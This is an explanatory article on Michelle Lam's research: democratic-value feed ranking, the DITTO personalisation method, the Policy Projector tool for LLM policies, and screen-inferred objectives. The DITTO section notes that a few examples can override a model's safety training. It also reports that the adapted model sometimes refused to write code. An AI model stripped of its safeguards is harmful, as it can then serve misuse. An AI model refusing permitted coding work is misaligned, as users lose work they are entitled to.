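Social media feeds are built to optimize an objective, usually engagement such as clicks and likes. Engagement is easy to count, but posts that stir up contempt for the opposing political party can score well on it. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Chenyan Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) asked whether a feed could take account of its effect on democracy directly. Jia and Lam contributed equally to the paper, which won a Best Paper award at CSCW 2024.

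Clicks do not show whether a user is losing faith in democracy, so the team needed another measure. Social scientists had spent years writing precise questions about such attitudes, and a language model can follow such questions. The team adapted an eight-part political science scale of anti-democratic attitudes. Three parts measure support for violence against the other party, for candidates who flout democratic rules, and for undemocratic practices in general. The others cover partisan animosity (hostility toward the other party), opposition to bipartisanship, distrust of other people, a desire to avoid political opponents, and a tendency to judge disputed facts by party loyalty. The team rewrote each part as an instruction for rating how strongly a post promotes the attitude, from 1 to 3, and added the ratings for a total between 8 and 24. The feed can then move high-scoring posts down.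 The original scale measured people's attitudes, so its record in surveys does not guarantee that it works for posts.

The first study therefore tested the idea with human raters, who agreed closely with one another. The researchers assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of seven conditions. Three used the ratings to move posts down, replace them or put a warning on them. The other four were an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, an ideologically balanced feed and no feed. Compared with the engagement-based feed, moving posts down reduced hostility toward the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them by 0.20. The researchers did not report a significant reduction from the warnings.

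These effects are small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the reordered feed would be less hostile than a random person who saw the engagement-based one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if reordering had no effect. But the effects appeared among both liberals and conservatives, and participants did not engage less, enjoy the feed less or see a threat to free speech.

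In the second study, GPT-4 rated the posts from written instructions, and its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.75. The third study repeated the experiment on 558 people, using GPT-4's scores instead of the human ratings, and moving posts down reduced hostility again, by 0.25 standard deviations. This is good evidence that software can replace the raters without weakening the effect. However, participants in both experiments read a feed of political posts the researchers had prepared, whereas on a real platform those posts would appear alongside everything else a person follows.

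Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the idea on a live platform. Jia, Hancock and Bernstein were coauthors, but Lam was not, and *Science* published the study in 2025. For ten days, the team used language models to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 consenting participants as they browsed, showing them either more or less content that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity. This changed affective polarization, meaning people's dislike of the other party rather than disagreement over issues. Because the posts came from the participants' own feeds, the study answers the main doubt about the earlier experiments, but ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

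These experiments leave open who should choose the value. Jia and colleagues point out that feeds already promote values, usually unstated ones, and that a written scale at least lets people see and adjust what the feed promotes. They present democratic attitudes as one example and suggest that communities could help choose others, such as well-being or cultural diversity. In their own study, though, political scientists defined the value, the researchers selected it and GPT-4 applied it. Parts of the definition are open to dispute. For example, a voter may sincerely believe that her party should refuse to compromise on abortion or immigration, and the scale would count a post urging this as opposition to bipartisanship. The participants on X had agreed to let researchers reorder their feeds, but a platform could adopt the same objective for all its users without asking them, as platforms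 already do with engagement.

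## Directing language models, mid-2024 to 2026

In 2024 Lam presented a paper, listed on dblp as *Granting Non-AI Experts Creative Control Over AI Systems*, at the UIST doctoral symposium, where PhD students discuss their dissertation research. The title summarizes her research program. Creative control goes further than serving on a jury or reporting to a developer, because it means deciding what a system produces. Her next projects were meant to give people this control through their own examples, written rules, and goals that software infers from a screen.

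### Learning from a few examples

In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), Omar Shaikh, Lam and colleagues argue that language models' writing sounds generic because developers train them on the pooled preferences of many people. Their method, DITTO, adapts a model to one person using fewer than ten examples of what that person wants. Shaikh led the work, and he, Lam and Joey Hejna contributed equally. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

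Suppose a mechanic wants a model to write to customers the way she does. She supplies seven of her emails, each with an instruction such as "tell a customer the repair will be late". DITTO first trains the model briefly to reproduce her emails. The model then writes, say, ten emails for each instruction, and DITTO assumes hers is better than each of the ten. This produces 70 comparisons without her having to judge anything. The model trains on these comparisons and writes a new batch, and the process repeats. DITTO also keeps the old batches and treats later attempts as better than earlier ones.

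Each comparison has a preferred text *w* and a rejected text *l*. Let *r*(*w*) be the probability that the current model would write *w*, divided by the probability that a fixed starting copy would, and define *r*(*l*) in the same way. Training reduces the loss

−log σ(α log *r*(*w*) − α log *r*(*l*))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and α controls how strongly the ratios count. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If α is 1 and training doubles the probability of the mechanic's email while halving that of the model's own attempt, the loss falls to 0.22. Ordinary training on examples only makes her emails more likely. DITTO also makes the model's own habits less likely, and the fresh batches matter because those habits change during training. When the team generated all the rejected texts at the start, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

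The team first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, with seven texts from each. GPT-4 compared pairs of outputs and rated DITTO's closer to the author's real writing in 77% of comparisons. Because GPT-4 tends to favor text like its own, the researchers also recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students used to prompting. Each wrote or edited four sample emails and then compared outputs for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, ahead of ordinary training on the same examples (55.5%), GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt (51.6%) and GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had written and refined (46.9%). Shaikh and colleagues report an average advantage of 19 percentage points across the benchmarks and the user study.

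DITTO won with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4. But the team didn't test other model families or sizes, and its human evaluation covered only emails. Training took 15 minutes, compared with two for the ordinary method. The adapted model also sometimes refused to write code, which the team fixed by turning off the adaptation for those requests.

DITTO can override a model's trained habits with a few examples, so it can also override safety training. In their ethics statement, the researchers say they expect it to be especially useful for this. They counter that large companies with limited transparency now control alignment. This is a reason to want alternatives, but it does not make misuse less likely.

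### Policy Maps

In a project at Apple, Lam worked on LLM policies, the rules developers set for what a language model should and should not do. A rule about violent content, for example, affects everyone who uses a product. Developers often state these policies as broad principles. On Bluesky, Lam compared applying such principles to specific cases with driving on an unfamiliar road guided by a generic driver's manual. A model may also apply a rule more broadly than its author intended. In *Policy Maps*, released in 2024 and presented at UIST 2025, Lam, Bigham and colleagues give the example of a rule about any "medical question". Its author may have meant only requests for medical advice, but the model may apply it to every question about medicine.

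The team's tool, Policy Projector, plots cases as dots, with similar responses close together, so that a policy designer can spot clusters that no rule covers. Each case consists of a user's input and the model's response. The designer groups cases into concepts, each with a name and a definition, and LLooM suggests more concepts. The designer then writes if-then rules that link concepts to actions. A rule can block a response, add a warning, or steer the model toward or away from a concept.

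One example is a feature that summarizes incoming messages. Someone writes about a picture of a bloodied woman with a chainsaw and wants to recreate the shot. The original model's summary mentions the blood and a severed head. A designer may want the recipient to know that the message is violent without having to read the gore, so she writes a rule that suppresses "graphic details" when a case contains both "violence" and "graphic details".

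A language model checks the case against both definitions and finds that both apply. The software then uses a few sample summaries that leave out the gore to train a small adjustment to the summarizing model's internal representations. With one sample, the summary still mentioned the woman stepping on a cut head. With three, it read: "The sender saw a violent picture that inspired them to remake the scene."

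All of this depends on the software recognizing the concepts. The team tested ten concepts on 30 cases each, and the software agreed with one researcher's labels 85.8% of the time. It found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged actually belonged. Lam and colleagues accept the false alarms because a designer will review the flagged cases. An automatic rule would act on them without review, and so would block or rewrite the wrong responses. The 99.2% is probably too high, because the sample included most of the flagged cases but only about one in twenty of the others, where any missed cases would be. A second researcher's labels also differed from the first's, though somewhat less often than the software's, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

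Steering was less reliable. For five concepts that designers wanted to suppress, the share of summaries in which a separate language model detected the concept fell from 72% to 31% after steering was trained on five samples. In one success, the original summary stated as fact that the Falkland Islands are considered part of Argentina, while the steered summary mentioned only that the sender was sharing information about the islands and Argentina's claim to them.

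### Twelve safety experts

Twelve Apple employees who worked on AI safety tried Policy Projector in hour-long sessions, using 400 emails and texts that testers had written to provoke bad summaries. They first looked for gaps in an existing list of harms, and four found none. With the tool, all 12 found gaps they had not mentioned before. They wrote 24 policies and defined 31 concepts of their own, 28 of them distinct. Every participant contributed at least one concept that no one else did, which suggests that a policy depends heavily on who helps write it.

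One expert wanted the feature to warn about threats instead of blocking them, because a recipient in danger needs to know. The same expert would generally allow obscenities but block them on children's devices. Another allowed mentions of death as long as the summary left out graphic violence. A general instruction to avoid harmful content would not settle any of these cases.

The version they used could join concepts only with "and", so the rule about threats applied only to messages that also contained violent content, graphic violence and interpersonal violence. It would not have covered a threat in mild language. The team later added "or" and "not".

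Eleven of the 12 experts found the tool helpful for writing policies. However, it came from their own company, and their field had almost no such tools. The team acknowledges that excitement about having one may have influenced their answers. Everyone also used the written list first, so they may have found some of the new gaps because they had more time to think. The study did not measure whether the tool led to better policies than the experts' usual documents and slides would have. The tool handled hundreds of cases, while a real product would have millions, and it did not measure how well a model followed a policy overall.

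Although Lam's research program is about non-experts, she and her colleagues chose safety specialists as participants because they currently write LLM policies and companies rarely let outsiders take part. Lam and her colleagues argue that making a policy map mainly requires knowledge of the setting where the AI will be used, so non-specialists could do it too, but their study did not test this claim.

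They illustrate wider uses with three invented scenarios, which they did not build or test. In one, a company team discusses a message about flag-burning, tries out a narrower rule, and keeps the old one after noticing cases from countries where flag-burning is illegal. In another, members of the public examine a company's map, point out gaps and propose concepts from their own communities. In the third, an outside auditor writes a map of particular harms and runs it on several companies' models to compare them.

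Public participation would depend on the company's consent, and the researchers propose it only for teams that are "willing". An outside audit would need only the models' responses, but a company could dispute the results because a language model may classify the same case differently from one run to the next. The researchers suggest using language models to explore new concepts and then training smaller, conventional classifiers for the established ones.

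### Just-in-time objectives

People who write a policy have to know what they want, but many chatbot users don't know or can't put it into words, and their vague requests get generic answers. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, CHI 2026) proposes that software infer a user's objective from what they are doing.

The system takes a screenshot or the text of a page and uses a language model to infer what the user is trying to achieve, considering details such as the stage of the work and its likely audience. The model returns several possible objectives, each with a name, a short description and a weight from 1 to 10. The system adds the highest-weighted objective to the instructions for generating several candidate outputs. Another language model scores the candidates against the same objective, and the system shows the user the best one. The user can edit the objective or choose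 a different one.

One participant, for example, was drafting a handbook for teaching assistants, and an unresolved comment on the page requested a clearer description of their role. When given no objective, the language model offered advice on teaching strategies. The new system inferred the objective "Enhance TA role description" and suggested specific examples to add to that section.

The team first tested the method on 70 screenshots that 14 people had taken during their ordinary work, then repeated the test online with 205 people and 410 screenshots. Participants compared outputs from the same language model with and without an objective. The percentages show how often they preferred the output with an objective.

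| Output | 14 participants | 205 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested experts to consult | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Designs for a software tool | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Feedback on the work | 71.4% | 66.1% |

In each study, participants rated the inferred objective accurate or very accurate about three quarters of the time. The larger study is better evidence that the method works for many kinds of task, but its participants chose their most important goal from three inferred objectives, or wrote their own, before the system produced anything. They wrote their own only 2.2% of the time, but they chose the objective with the highest weight just 42.9% of the time. The 66% to 71% win rates were therefore achieved with a person correcting the software's guess, and a fully automatic system might do worse. Participants had also picked moments when they thought AI could help.

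In the third study, 17 people, including the 14 from the first, used Poppins, a browser extension built on the method, in hour-long sessions. Poppins can simulate feedback from relevant experts or write a small program for the task. A science fiction writer got a "Character Emotion Tracker", which showed that a character came across as proud of her work, which the writer had not intended.

Participants rated the overall quality of the simulated experts' help at 2.0 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.41 for an ordinary chatbot. Lam and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their test result (*z* = −1.75) passes the usual threshold only if one assumes in advance that Poppins could not be worse. They found no significant difference in usefulness, relevance or control, and describe the analysis as exploratory. Poppins also gave its experts background material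 from the web, which the chatbot lacked, so the inferred objective may not explain the whole difference. The custom programs did no better than the chatbot, with 59% of participants rating their quality as good or very good, compared with 65% for the chatbot.

### Wrong guesses and privacy

A single screenshot can mislead the system about what somebody wants. More subtly, a plausible guess can replace the person's own goal. The researchers noticed that participants quickly accepted objectives that weren't clearly wrong, and worry that people could drift toward work that suits a language model, such as producing a visible document instead of thinking a problem through.

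They answer that language models already pursue objectives that users cannot see, and that their system at least shows one and lets the user change it. They also suggest pausing occasionally so that people can enter their own goals, or asking about long-term aims to guide the guesses.

Their own sessions weaken the first answer. Some participants said they wanted to change a tool, or moved the cursor over the controls, but didn't make the change. Editing took several clicks, and producing a new tool could take minutes. People have less control than the design suggests if they can edit an objective but rarely do, and this matters more for Lam's program than the win rates do.

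Privacy is the other concern, because the software has to see the user's screen. Poppins captures a page only when the user clicks a button, and all the participants had consented. A version that captured the screen continuously would make better guesses but could record messages or documents that the user never meant to share. Lam and colleagues say that such products will need ways to pause recording and clear the history, along with software that limits what the system sees and remembers. The studies did not test these safeguards.

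### Other projects and current role

Lam is also the second author of *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper led by Dora Zhao on inferring users' motivations from their unstructured interactions, according to *Michelle S. Lam*. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), a position paper by Kaitlyn Zhou, Lam and eight others, considers the people whom research based on observed computer use can miss. An announcement that Lam reposted on Bluesky noted that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025, and argued that AI research is being shaped around those who have adopted the technology. Lam helped organize workshops on human-centered evaluation and auditing of language models at CHI in 2024 and 2025.

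In August 2026 the Stanford HCI Group still listed Lam under "PhD and Post-Doc Students", a combined category that does not show whether she had finished her doctorate.
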